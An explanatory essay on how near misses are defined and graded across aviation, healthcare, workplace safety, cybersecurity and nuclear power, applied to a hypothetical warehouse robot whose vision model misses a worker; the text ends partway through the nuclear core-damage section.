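# Classifying near misses in AI systems that could cause physical harm

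## What a near miss is

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a load slips from a crane and lands on empty ground, or two aircraft pass closer than they should. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical works and hospitals collect reports of near misses to learn how an accident might happen before one does. The same need exists for AI systems that can physically hurt people, such as driverless vehicles, robots and some medical devices.

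The short definition is too broad, because almost any event could have caused harm if enough else had been different. A usable definition must limit how much may differ and specify the harm. Many published definitions leave the limit, the harm or both vague.

### The accident sequence

Safety engineers commonly describe an accident as a sequence. Suppose a 900 kg driverless vehicle moves goods around a warehouse where people also work. The *hazard* is the source of danger, here a heavy machine moving among people, and it exists for as long as the vehicle runs. The *initiating event* is the first failure or disturbance. In this example, the vehicle's vision model, the software that recognises objects in camera images, fails to detect a worker in the aisle. *Barriers* are measures that designers and operators have put in place to stop such a sequence or limit its harm, such as a laser scanner,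 an emergency-stop button or a speed limit. A *recovery* occurs when a person or system halts a sequence already under way. If every barrier fails and there is no recovery, the vehicle hits the worker. This is an *accident*, an event in which the harm in question occurs.

A large hazard can pose a small risk if good barriers make harm unlikely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers of the most capable AI models argue that their systems are safe, gives the usual definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Good barriers lower that probability without changing the hazard. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) applies this to stored energy in a study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and bases a barrier's value on its response time and its independence from other barriers. In the warehouse, a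 scanner that runs on the same computer as the vision model can fail along with it, and a scanner that reacts only after the vehicle has covered the last metre is too late to help.

A near miss comes close to the end of this sequence. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, call any interrupted accident sequence an accident precursor, and they reserve "near miss" in its strict sense for a sequence that was almost complete. The further the sequence runs before something interrupts it, the better the term fits. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) defines a near miss more precisely, as a sequence in which one further event would have produced the accident. However, the number of missing events depends on how finely the analyst divides the sequence. For example, "the vehicle reached the worker" can count as one event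 or as three, in which the scanner gave no signal, the vehicle kept its speed, and the worker did not look up. Gnoni and Saleh accept that the boundary is partly subjective and leave organisations to refine it for their own purposes.

Some barriers fail long before anything else goes wrong. Gnoni and Saleh give the example of a nuclear plant whose emergency power system has broken down. The fault stays hidden until the main supply also fails, and then it allows the sequence to progress towards a core meltdown. The warehouse equivalent would be a scanner that someone unplugged last week. On the strict reading, this is a dangerous condition rather than a near miss, because no sequence has begun. However, Gnoni and Saleh point out that companies' near-miss reporting systems usually include such conditions and unsafe acts too. Two companies with the same equipment and the same events can therefore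 record very different numbers of near misses.

The sequence is a simplification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, notes that safety science has moved beyond older models such as the "Swiss cheese" model. That model pictures barriers as slices with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The paper criticizes the model for treating failure as random. Managers who cut maintenance, for example, may weaken all the barriers at once. The sequence is still useful for recording where an event stopped, but less useful for explaining why it got that far.

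It can also be hard to agree on where a sequence of events starts when AI is involved. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether a wrongly specified goal is a hazard in any system, or only in a superintelligent one that schemes. This difficulty doesn't arise when a vision model misses a worker, which is one reason to begin with that example.

### The OSHA definition

A widespread definition of a near miss is attributed to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety. The Texas Department of Insurance reproduces a version in *near misses*, which defines a near miss as a potential hazard or incident with no property damage or injury, but where, given a slight "shift in time or position, damage or injury easily could have occurred".

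If a spanner falls from a scaffold and lands a metre from a worker, the event meets the definition, because the spanner would have hit her if she had stood a metre to the left or walked past two seconds later. Whether an event qualifies depends largely on the words "slight" and "easily", and the definition puts no figure on either. A metre is plainly slight for a falling spanner, but it is a matter of judgement whether ten metres or half an hour would be.

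The definition also restricts which changes an investigator may imagine. The worker or the spanner could have been somewhere else, or there at another moment. Read literally, the definition does not allow the investigator to imagine that a piece of equipment had failed. If a net under the scaffold catches the spanner, moving the worker a metre changes nothing, because the net would still have caught it. The investigator would have to imagine the net gone for an injury to occur, and that is not a shift in time or position. Few safety managers would read the definition so strictly, but its wording does favour events in which only placement or timing prevented harm to people.

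OSHA's other texts define near misses differently. Its guide for employers, OSHA (2015), describes a near miss or "close call" as an incident that could have caused serious injury or illness but did not, often because of luck. This definition leaves out property damage and minor injuries, and it sets no test of closeness. OSHA's web page *Incident Investigation* includes incidents in which a worker might have been hurt had the circumstances been slightly different. This definition does require closeness, but it lets any circumstance vary, including the net. OSHA's manual for its field staff widens the harm to include environmental damage and even an interruption to normal operation. The University of Utah's *A near miss* quotes a fact sheet from OSHA and the National Safety Council that requires only that the event had "the potential" to cause injury, illness or damage.

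The caught spanner is a near miss under the fact sheet's definition, but arguably not under the slight-shift wording. If an organisation adopts "the OSHA definition" without specifying which one, it remains unclear which events to record.

### Near miss to which harm?

Suppose the warehouse vehicle clips a rack and brings several hundred kilograms of stock down on a spot a worker left three seconds earlier. The event is an accident for property, because the company has lost the stock, but a near miss for the worker's life.

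Definitions that group all harms together leave out the second description. The US Forest Service defines an accident as any unplanned event that results in injury or property damage, however minor, and a near miss as an event that narrowly misses being an accident. Under these definitions the fallen stock is only an accident, and a reader of the log sees only a damaged rack. The slight-shift wording has the same effect because it excludes any event with property damage. In an October 2025 study for the US Department of Defense, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues use a looser definition, an event with the potential for serious consequences but "few, if any, consequences". The fallen stock can still count as a near miss under this definition, though someone has to decide what "few" means.

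It is cleaner to name the harm each time. The fallen stock was an accident with respect to property and a near miss with respect to life. Degrees of injury can be treated the same way. A vehicle that bruises a worker's foot has caused an accident with respect to minor injury. It may also be a near miss with respect to death, but the investigator has to test closeness separately for each harm. Falling stock that just misses a worker is a near miss for one death but hardly one for the collapse of the building, even if someone can describe how the whole row of racks might have fallen.

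The word "incident" is similarly ambiguous. OSHA's guide for employers uses it for events that caused harm and for events that could have. Oregon OSHA's *Accident & Incident Investigation*, a state training workbook, uses it only for near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites work by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which found that definitions of an AI incident also differ on whether near misses qualify and whether anyone must have been harmed. A count of "incidents" is therefore hard to interpret unless its compiler states which definition was used.

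### Counting, seriousness and reporting

Three questions about an event are separate: whether it counts as a near miss, how serious it was, and whether anyone has a duty to report it. Any combination of answers is possible. A supervisor who says "nobody got hurt, so there's nothing to report" is treating the three as one question.

OSHA treats whether an event is a near miss, how seriously to take it and whether it must be reported as separate questions. Whether the falling spanner counts as a near miss depends on the definition. How seriously to take it depends on what might have happened. *Conduct Incident Investigations*, an OSHA worksheet for employers, advises a more thorough investigation where slightly different circumstances could have caused death or serious injury. According to the 2015 guide, employers must report work-related deaths to OSHA within 8 hours, and inpatient hospitalisations,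 amputations and losses of an eye within 24. These requirements never cover a near miss for injury, however close it came to killing someone, but OSHA still urges employers to investigate it.

A company can also be required to investigate an incident without having to report it to the authorities. According to J. J. Keller's *incident investigations*, the US rule on highly hazardous chemicals requires an employer to start an investigation within 48 hours of any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one. The rule therefore covers near misses, but the investigation it requires is internal.

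A regulator that sets the reporting threshold too high will miss significant events, especially kinds that nobody anticipated, but one that sets it too low will get so many false alarms that people come to see the system as worthless. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) describes this trade-off and adds that people can report an event in order to find out how significant it was, without having to judge that first. It also warns that a precise definition of what to report may be impossible for new or immature technologies, which is a problem for anyone drafting such rules for AI.

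Some organisations deliberately combine the type of an event and its severity in a single classification. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, reserves the word "precursor" for events above a set level of severity. This saves effort where good risk models exist, but if an event is wrongly judged to be minor, it is left out of the record and later analysts cannot correct the mistake. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, a framework for hospitals, avoids this problem by recording the type of event and its potential severity in separate fields on the form.

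### Why industries with few accidents study near misses

Aviation and nuclear power have few accidents, yet they are among the industries that have collected near misses the longest. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that these industries investigate each accident in great detail but have few to learn from, and that it is hard to tell a real warning sign from a coincidence in a single accident. The threat of legal liability can also obscure the causes while the parties argue over blame. Near misses are more frequent and do far less harm. The National Academy of Engineering borrows the phrase "small histories" for them, meaning fragments of what an organisation would go through if the accident happened. Near misses may also keep people alert in places where nothing has gone badly wrong for years.

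Near misses can also expose errors in a risk model. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's vision model misses one worker in 1,000 and its scanner also misses one in 1,000. If the risk model treats these failures as independent, it predicts that both will occur once in a million encounters. But dust in the air might blind both systems at once. Joint failures would then happen far more often than predicted, and a log of near misses could show this before anyone died.

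Near-miss reports help prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. Tamuz describes how analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential US scheme, noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the wake turbulence of Boeing 757s they were following at the prescribed distance. The finding did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, and nobody acted until wake turbulence had led to several accidents.

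The National Academy of Engineering describes other disasters that followed near misses, including the Concorde crash and the Paddington rail crash in London. People assembled these accounts afterwards, and the Academy itself warns of hindsight bias. The accounts show that there were warnings, but not how many similar warnings led to nothing.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying AI adopt near-miss reporting, with easy reporting channels and a routine for turning reports into new tests, changed interfaces and better guidance for operators. The argument from the scarcity of accidents seems to fit new AI systems well, since a machine in service for a few months has had little time to accumulate them.

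### One failure, four cases

In each of the following harder hypothetical cases, the warehouse vehicle's vision model has the same fault, the vehicle takes the same path down the same aisle, and nobody is hurt. The cases differ in what, if anything, prevented the fault from causing an injury.

- **Case A.** The vision model fails to detect a worker in the aisle. A laser scanner that works independently of the model detects her and stops the vehicle.
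- **Case B.** The model fails to detect the worker and the vehicle keeps going. She sees it and jumps clear.
- **Case C.** The model fails to detect the worker and the vehicle keeps going. A visiting contractor, who works for neither the warehouse nor the manufacturer, presses the emergency stop.
- **Case D.** The model would have failed to detect a worker in the aisle, but the aisle is empty, because the shift ended a minute earlier.

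## How hazardous industries draw the line

Whether each of these four cases counts as a near miss depends on whose rule applies. Aircraft accident investigators look at how likely an accident was. Hospitals that follow the World Health Organization (WHO) look at whether the error reached the patient. Other rules use a list of event types, what would happen if the same fault occurred again, or whether harm was possible at all.

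### A high probability of an accident

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Since a 1992 amendment, the rules have also covered "serious incidents". Annex 13 defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances point to "a high probability of an accident" and that differs from an accident only in its outcome (quoted in *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents*, UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch, 2024).

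An incident can be serious even when it causes little damage, as a take-off from Belfast in July 2017 shows. Someone had entered an outside air temperature of −52°C into the flight computer of a Boeing 737 when the true figure was 16°C, so the engines delivered only 60% of their maximum thrust. The pilots did not recognise the slow acceleration until they were close to the end of the runway. The aircraft lifted off at the end, struck a 36 cm runway light 29 m beyond it, climbed away slowly and flew on to Corfu undamaged. Only the light was broken, but the AAIB investigated the event as a serious incident because the aircraft had avoided a further collision only because the terrain beyond the runway was gentle and free of obstacles.

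The definition puts no figure on "high", so each country decides for itself. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) explains a method that ICAO added to the annex's guidance in 2020. The investigator first considers whether the incident could credibly have grown into an accident. If not, it is an ordinary incident. Otherwise, the investigator looks at the defences that still stood between the incident and an accident, such as crew training, air traffic control, warning systems, duplicate equipment and the flat ground beside a runway. Defences that worked count, as do any behind them, but those that failed do not. The defences were "effective" if several would have had to fail together for an accident to happen. They were "limited" if few or none remained, or if the accident "was only avoided due to providence". An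 event is a serious incident only if an accident was credible and the defences were limited. Hong Kong's Air Accident Investigation Authority uses the same analysis.

The same failure can therefore be classified differently depending on the circumstances. If a small piston aircraft's only engine stops, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau would call it a serious incident over a city or mountains, but an ordinary incident over an airfield. If one engine of a twin-engined jet stops in cruise, the most credible outcome is that the crew will divert and land, so there is no accident to assess. Two aircraft on a collision course are harder to classify. The defences were probably effective if both crews had collision-warning systems and followed the instructions, but plainly limited if the controller noticed only when the aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other.

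*Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, published by Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI), reproduces an older text of the annex that defined a serious incident by circumstances indicating "that an accident nearly occurred". The two wordings can lead to different classifications when a strong defence acts late. The two crews who obeyed their collision warnings may well have nearly collided, but because the systems in both cockpits were working, a collision was perhaps never very likely.

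Annex 13 also limits the period in which an event can count as an accident or serious incident. For a crewed aircraft, the period runs from the moment anyone boards with the intention of flight until everyone has left. In July 2013 a fire broke out in a parked and empty Boeing 787 at Heathrow and badly damaged the rear fuselage. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the fire did not meet the definition of an accident or a serious incident. Its chief inspector used his national powers to treat it as a serious incident, and the investigation produced fourteen safety recommendations. For an uncrewed aircraft, the period runs from when it is ready to move for flight until it comes to rest and its engine shuts down. Anyone writing a similar rule for robots would have to decide whether it covers a machine that is charging or under repair.

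### Lists of event types

In the UK, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR) list the types of "dangerous occurrence" that employers must report. An employer only has to check whether an event matches an entry on the list and does not have to estimate how likely an injury was.

Aviation also has a list, but it is meant as a guide. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) gives typical examples of serious incidents, such as a take-off from a taxiway, a passenger cabin fire that the crew put out, and a pilot becoming incapacitated in flight, and states that the list is not exhaustive. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reports that some countries were nevertheless using ICAO's list as a checklist.

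A checklist can include too much or too little. The British list includes any near collision that required an avoidance manoeuvre. That covers the two crews who obeyed their collision warnings, though their case would probably count as an ordinary incident under the analysis of remaining defences. A checklist also misses any dangerous event that nobody thought to list, which is more likely with new technology.

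Under Australian rules that took effect in 2023, operators must report every event of a listed type, and investigators then judge whether an accident was highly probable. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau says people should also report unlisted events that seem to meet this probability test. Dividing the work this way makes sense because a pilot can recognise a fire but may be unable to judge how many defences were left. Even investigators can find this hard at first, since early information is often incomplete or wrong. AAIB asks people to report if in doubt.

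### Contact with the patient

Hospitals often classify an event by whether it reached the patient and whether it caused harm. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) defines a near miss as "an incident which did not reach the patient". In its example, staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line. If someone notices before the infusion starts, the event is a near miss. If the blood goes in but happens to be compatible, the event is a "no harm incident". If the patient reacts to the blood and dies, it is a "harmful incident".

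The WHO definition excludes the more alarming of the two harmless events. When a patient receives the wrong blood and it happens to match, only the patient's blood group has prevented a death. An aircraft accident investigator would probably consider this the closest kind of near miss. A hospital that follows the WHO definition will leave it out, so the hospital's count of near misses and an airline's will measure different things.

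Whether contact occurred is also a poor measure of how close an event came to causing harm. A wrong label caught by a pharmacist in the basement and one caught by a nurse with her hand on the valve are both near misses, although the second came closer to harming the patient. Cases A, B and C in the warehouse would also be classified the same way, because the vehicle touched nobody, whether a scanner, the worker herself or a visitor prevented the collision.

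The advantage of this test is that two people who read the same record will usually agree on whether the patient received the blood, even if they disagree about how probable a death was. Some cases are still awkward to classify. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, gives two examples. If a nurse discovers a dispensing error while preparing to give the medicine, the event is a near miss. If the nurse hands over the wrong medicine and the patient recognises it and refuses to take it, the event is an incident. The patient swallows nothing in either case, so an error must be able to "reach" the patient without the medicine entering the body. The wording also fits omissions badly, because when a nurse forgets a dose, the problem is that nothing reaches the patient.

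The WHO framework uses a separate term, "reportable circumstance", for dangerous conditions in which nothing has happened yet. Its examples are a busy intensive care unit that is badly understaffed for a whole shift, and a defibrillator that staff take to an emergency and find broken but turn out not to need. The framework is slightly inconsistent, because it lists the reportable circumstance as a kind of incident but defines it as a situation in which "no incident occurred". WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) keeps only the near miss, the no harm incident and the harmful incident as types of incident.

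The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public hospital system, counts some events as close calls even if they reached the patient. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Glossary of Patient Safety Terms* defines a "close call" as an event or situation that could have led to an accident, injury or illness but did not, "either by chance or through timely intervention". A wrong unit of blood is therefore a close call whether someone stopped the transfusion in time or the blood happened to match. The glossary uses "near miss" as a synonym, so the term covers more there than it does at WHO. The department gives close calls the same level of scrutiny as events that injured someone, and scores both for severity and probability to decide what kind of review they need. The glossary is an archived copy. According to the department's inspector general (VA OIG), a new directive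 replaced the underlying handbook in March 2023, with largely similar language on the patient safety programme.

### What would happen next time

US rules require medical device manufacturers to report some malfunctions even if they harmed no one. According to the regulation reproduced in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer must report a malfunction to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if a repeat of the malfunction would be "likely" to kill or seriously injure someone, or to play a part in doing so.

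The manufacturer does not have to estimate whether the fault will recur, because the FDA states in its guidance, "We presume that once the malfunction has occurred it will recur." If an infusion pump runs ten times too fast in a storeroom, with no patient connected, the manufacturer must still consider what the fault would do to a patient if it happened again. The same applies if a nurse sees the pump racing and switches it off, because the manufacturer cannot rely on luck or quick thinking to prevent harm next time.

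The threshold for reporting a device malfunction is lower than the regulation's word "likely" suggests. According to the FDA, a malfunction is reportable if the chance that a recurrence would cause death or serious injury is "not remote". A 1% chance of death would probably meet that test, though few people would call it likely. Such a wide test brings in many reports, and malfunctions account for most of the device reports the FDA receives each year, according to its notice on malfunction reporting.

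The test has a large gap, because a manufacturer need not report an event that it decides was solely the result of user error, provided nobody died or was seriously injured. The FDA advises the manufacturer to keep the information on file, and observes that such errors often reflect problems with a device's labelling or user interface. A nurse who types 50 instead of 5 on a confusing screen, and corrects it in time, may have found a design fault that the regulator never hears about. For AI products that people supervise, it would matter a great deal who decides that the user was solely at fault.

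The recurrence test also requires a malfunction. In Cases A, B and C the vision model missed a worker, so we can imagine that fault happening again. In Case D the aisle was empty, so there was no worker for the model to detect. An engineer who later adds a person to the camera images and replays them can show that the model would have failed, but it is debatable whether the model has already malfunctioned.

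### Any potential for harm

The widest legal definition among these rules is in the European Union's cybersecurity law, the *NIS 2 Directive* (2022). It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or the services of a network, but that "was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". *Article 6 definitions* also defines an incident as an event that does compromise them. Near misses and incidents therefore differ only in the outcome, much as in aviation, but the directive does not require that harm was probable or close.

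The two halves of the phrase cover different situations. Security staff "successfully prevent" an attack when they block it. An attack can also fail to materialise without their involvement, for example because the attacker made a mistake. Like the Veterans Affairs definition, the directive covers both.

Without a test of how close an event came to causing harm, it is hard to say where the category of near misses ends. A company's mail filter may stop thousands of fraudulent messages a day, any of which could have compromised something. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) concludes that it is unclear what counts as a near miss in cybersecurity. It proposes sorting near misses by whether a person or a system prevented the harm, and whether they did so by acting or by refraining from action. This helps to describe an event once someone has decided to record it,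 but it doesn't settle which events to record. The paper refers to attacks stopped "just in time", yet its examples include an employee who correctly suspects a fraudulent email and deletes it, which is routine in most offices.

### Is an outdated procedure a near miss?

The chemical industry sometimes even counts faults that have not started any sequence of events as near misses. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, publishes the Beacon, a monthly safety sheet for plant workers. The January 2026 issue, *Near-misses predict future incidents*, opens with two examples. A maintenance worker unbolts a valve on a compressed-air line that colleagues believed was empty, and some pressure blows out without hurting anyone. An operator on his rounds finds the caps missing from several sample points, though nothing has leaked.

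The sheet's other examples include a worker who finds that the operating procedure in use is not the latest version, an instrument that is out of calibration, an inspection report with missing data, and a pallet of raw materials that has sat on the dock for several days when it should be in the warehouse.

The escaping air fits the glossary definition that CCPS prints on the same page, which requires an "unplanned sequence of events" that could have caused harm "if conditions were different or were allowed to progress". The old document in a binder does not fit, because it is not a sequence of events and nothing has begun that could progress. At most, it is what WHO once called a reportable circumstance, and even that required "significant potential for harm". Gnoni and Saleh's strict definition excludes such conditions, as does *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose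 AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which calls them "hazards" or "situations".

There is still a good argument for using "near miss" in the wide sense. CCPS reasons that small faults reveal weaknesses in the systems that keep a plant safe, and that correcting them early may prevent something worse. One outdated procedure may mean little, but twenty in a year would suggest that nobody controls the documents, and the next one might give the wrong pressure for a reactor. Staff who waited for an accident sequence to begin would find the problem later and at greater risk. The wide sense is also easy to teach, because workers report whatever looks wrong without deciding how close it came to hurting anyone.

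The main argument against inviting reports on everything is volume. WHO cites a large hospital in the English Midlands that receives 30,000 reports a year. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about eight or nine full-time analysts. WHO also reproduces a comparison by the safety researcher Carl Macrae, who found that other industries focus on incidents that give serious, specific or surprising insights and avoid "swamping" the system, whereas healthcare tends to invite reports on everything and celebrate the total. But WHO does not conclude that high volume is bad in itself. Most airlines collect many reports and still investigate most incidents, because they pay for the staff to do it.

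To reduce the burden, CCPS requires workers to report near misses while allowing the company not to investigate each one. That makes sense for a misplaced pallet, but the permission covers all near misses, which the sheet describes as minor events. The Belfast take-off was a near miss in the ordinary sense, and it was not minor. If a company uses the same label for misplaced pallets and for aircraft that barely leave the ground, its managers may learn to treat all near misses as a formality.

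Investigating a narrow category of near misses can be nearly as productive as investigating accidents. Over the twenty years to mid-2023, the AAIB averaged about 48 field investigations a year across all kinds of flying. In commercial and emergency-service flying, it investigated 126 accidents and 279 incidents and serious incidents. It made safety recommendations after 65 of the accidents (52%) and 116 of the others (42%). The investigators chose which of these events to pursue, and presumably picked the promising ones, so the 42% rate can't be assumed for near misses in general. Investigating minor events such as misplaced pallets would probably lead to far fewer recommendations.

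On balance, the outdated procedure is worth reporting but should have a different label from the escaping air. A plant can collect both through the same form, recording the outdated procedure as a hazardous condition and the escaping air as a near miss. This keeps the early warning without inflating the count of near misses.

### One wrong dose under five tests

Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 mg of morphine and the hospital pharmacy sends up a syringe containing 50 mg. The nurse reads the label at the bedside, sees the mistake and does not give the injection. The table applies each test to this event, even those that cover only aircraft or computer networks.

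| Test | Where it is used | Question | Answer for the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Serious incidents in aviation | Was an accident highly probable, given the defences that remained? | Depends on what other checks were in place |
| Contact with the victim | Near misses in the WHO framework | Did the error reach the patient? | No, so it is a near miss |
| Listed type | Dangerous occurrences in UK workplaces | Is this kind of event on the list? | Probably not |
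| Recurrence | Reports of device malfunctions in the US | Would the same malfunction be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again? | No device malfunctioned, so there is nothing to report |
| Any potential | Close calls at Veterans Affairs, near misses in EU network security and in the CCPS glossary | Could the event have caused harm? | Yes, so it counts |

The story doesn't give enough facts to apply the probability test. A tenfold overdose of morphine can kill, so a fatal accident is credible. But the same error and outcome could be classified differently depending on what other checks were in place. If the hospital requires the nurse to scan the syringe and a colleague to check it before any injection, two more checks remained after she read the label, and the defences look effective under the aviation method. If she only happened to glance at the label and nothing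 else would have stopped the injection, the defences were limited, and the event would be the hospital's equivalent of a serious incident.

The result of the contact test can depend on who notices the error. If a nurse hands a patient the wrong tablet and the patient notices, IHI's examples would class the event as an incident rather than a near miss. Under the Veterans Affairs definition, it is a close call whoever notices.

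The recurrence test gives this result only because the US rule is limited to devices. If an infusion pump had delivered ten times the dose on its display and the nurse had stopped it at once, the manufacturer would have to report the malfunction. The same reasoning applies to the pharmacy's mistake, since a less attentive nurse might give the next syringe. American hospitals once had a version of the test that covered more than devices. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, used to include the risk of death or serious injury in its definition of a "sentinel event". According to the archived glossary of the VA National Center for Patient Safety, this covered any variation in a process where "a recurrence would carry a significant chance" of a serious outcome. Under that definition, the 50 mg syringe arguably belonged in the same category as a fatal overdose.

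## How the seriousness of a near miss is graded

Organisations grade near misses to decide how much effort to spend on each one. Because a near miss causes little or no actual harm, most grading methods are based on what might have happened. They consider the event's *potential severity*, which is the worst harm it could credibly have caused, and how close it came to causing that harm. Some methods express closeness as a *conditional probability of harm*, the chance that harm would follow given the failures that did occur. Others use rougher scales, such as the lettered airprox categories for aircraft that pass too near each other.

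### Event Risk Classification

Many companies rate risks on a matrix of severity and likelihood. This works for a hazard but is awkward for an event that has already happened. Slides on the UK Flight Safety Committee's website (UKFSC, 2008) give an invented example in which a maintenance error weakens the brakes of an aircraft with 110 passengers. The aircraft almost runs off the end of the runway, and the only damage is a few blown tyres. An analyst could rate the severity of the blown tyres, of an overrun that kills a few people, or of one that kills everybody. Likelihood is also unclear, because the near-overrun has already happened and the chance of another one is a separate matter.

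The slides present the work of Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS), a working group that developed Event Risk Classification (ERC) for airlines. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) explains the procedure. The analyst first supposes that the event had escalated into an accident and picks the most credible outcome, which may be milder than the worst one imaginable. The analyst then judges how effective the remaining barriers were, much as investigators do under Annex 13. The probability of the event itself plays no part, as training slides from ICAO point out. The two answers lead to a score:

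| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Barriers limited | Barriers minimal | Barriers not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: aircraft lost or several deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix has thirteen cells, because the bottom row counts as one. Moving up a row from minor to major, or from major to catastrophic, multiplies the score by about five. ICAO groups the scores into green, yellow and red bands, and a high score may require urgent action. Companies may change both the scores and the bands.

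For the near-overrun, the most credible accident is probably a slow overrun with a few injuries and perhaps one or two deaths, which is a major accident. If little more than the last stretch of runway prevented it, the barriers were minimal and the score is 100. An analyst who thought that everyone on board would have died would score it 500. The method limits disagreement to two judgements, but analysts can still differ on which accident was most credible and how effective the remaining barriers were.

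An airline can also add up its scores over a year to see whether its risk is rising. The total can mislead, because 2,500 could come from one event in which there was nothing effective to prevent a catastrophe, or from 2,500 events that could not have hurt anyone. In the second case, the total may rise only because staff are reporting more. The scores are also weights that the working group chose, not measurements, so an event that scores 500 is not necessarily five times as dangerous as one that scores 100.

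ICAO recommends the method as simple and practical but lists several limits. A company must first model the barriers in its own operation. The method assumes that accidents develop one step after another, an assumption many safety researchers now reject. Nobody has reviewed the method since 2010, and the working group no longer meets. ICAO also states that the group intended it only for aviation. A robot manufacturer could borrow the matrix but would have to define its own outcomes and barriers.

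### How the European scheme scores barriers

Aviation authorities in the European Union use a similar but more detailed method, the European Risk Classification Scheme. EU Monitor's *Delegated regulation 2020/2034* (2020) reproduces the opening of the law that established it. The scheme is meant to let authorities in different countries grade events in the same way. Under the law, the grade reflects the risk an event posed, not its outcome.

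The analyst begins with severity. According to EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020), this means choosing the most likely type of accident, such as a collision with terrain, and then estimating how many people could have died. The estimate depends on the size of the aircraft and on whether it was near a populated area. Sassofia's *Introducing the European Safety Risk Classification Scheme* (2024), from a training company, gives the resulting letters:

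- X for more than 100 possible deaths
- S for 20 to 100
- M for 2 to 19
- I for one
- E for none

Some types of accident are never given certain letters. For example, a collision with terrain is never graded below I, presumably because it could always kill someone on board.

The second variable is probability, which the analyst derives from barriers. According to TrustFlight, whose software includes the scheme, there are eight barriers, each with a fixed weight. The analyst decides whether each barrier stopped the event, was still in reserve, had failed or was irrelevant, then adds up the weights of those that stopped the event or were still in reserve. A high total means that the event was far from becoming an accident. The letter and the total together place the event in the final matrix.

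The Belfast take-off shows how the two parts combine. A full Boeing 737 carries well over 100 people, so a collision just after take-off could merit an X. The crew recognised the problem late, so there are few barriers to count. The event would rank near the top of the matrix despite the trivial damage. If the pilot of a two-seat aircraft made a similar mistake, the letter would be M at most, unless people on the ground were at risk.

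Fixed weights make scores from different countries easier to compare, but they give a barrier the same weight however good it is. A warning system that gives frequent false alarms, and that pilots have learned to ignore, counts as much as a reliable one if the analyst marks both as still in reserve. ERC lets analysts account for the difference, but two analysts may do so differently.

### The probability of core damage

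The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaces these judgements with a calculation for one harm, damage to a reactor's core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a 1978 review of an earlier study of reactor risk. The reviewers recommended that the NRC apply the study's methods to events at working plants. The inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also called for systematic study of operating experience.

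Nuclear power plants send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports on certain events. A contractor reviews about 100 to 200 of them in full each year, and screening removes about 85% of all reports. For the rest, an analyst uses a computer model of the plant. The model contains the sequences of failures that could damage the core, with a probability for each failure.

Some events begin with a disturbance, such as an unexpected shutdown or the loss of electricity from the grid. For these, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

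CCDP = P(core damage | the initiating event and the failures that occurred)

The vertical bar means "given". The analyst sets the probability of the initiating event to 1, because it happened, and marks the equipment that failed as failed. Barriers that worked keep their normal probability of failure. Suppose the grid supply fails, and only one of a plant's two emergency generators starts. If such generators fail to start 2% of the time, the analyst uses 2% as the failure probability of the one that started.

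The analyst assumes that the barriers that worked could have failed, because the aim is to estimate how often events with the same failures would end in core damage. A plant that relied on one generator, for example, was in a dangerous position even if the generator started. If the analyst treated every barrier that worked as certain to work, the calculated probability of core damage would be zero for every near miss, because the core was not damaged in any of them.

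An event at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in September 1994 shows the effect of this rule. While the plant was shut down, its operators carried out two operations together that they should have kept separate, and 9,200 gallons of reactor coolant flowed into a storage tank. They recognised the problem immediately and closed a valve, and the remaining coolant warmed by only 7°F. The NRC nevertheless put the probability of core damage at 3 in 1,000, because the operators might not have reacted as well.

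Other events involve no disturbance, only a safety system that was broken for a time. For these cases the NRC calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the period of the fault. For small probabilities this is approximately:

ΔCDP ≈ (rate of core damage with the fault − normal rate) × duration

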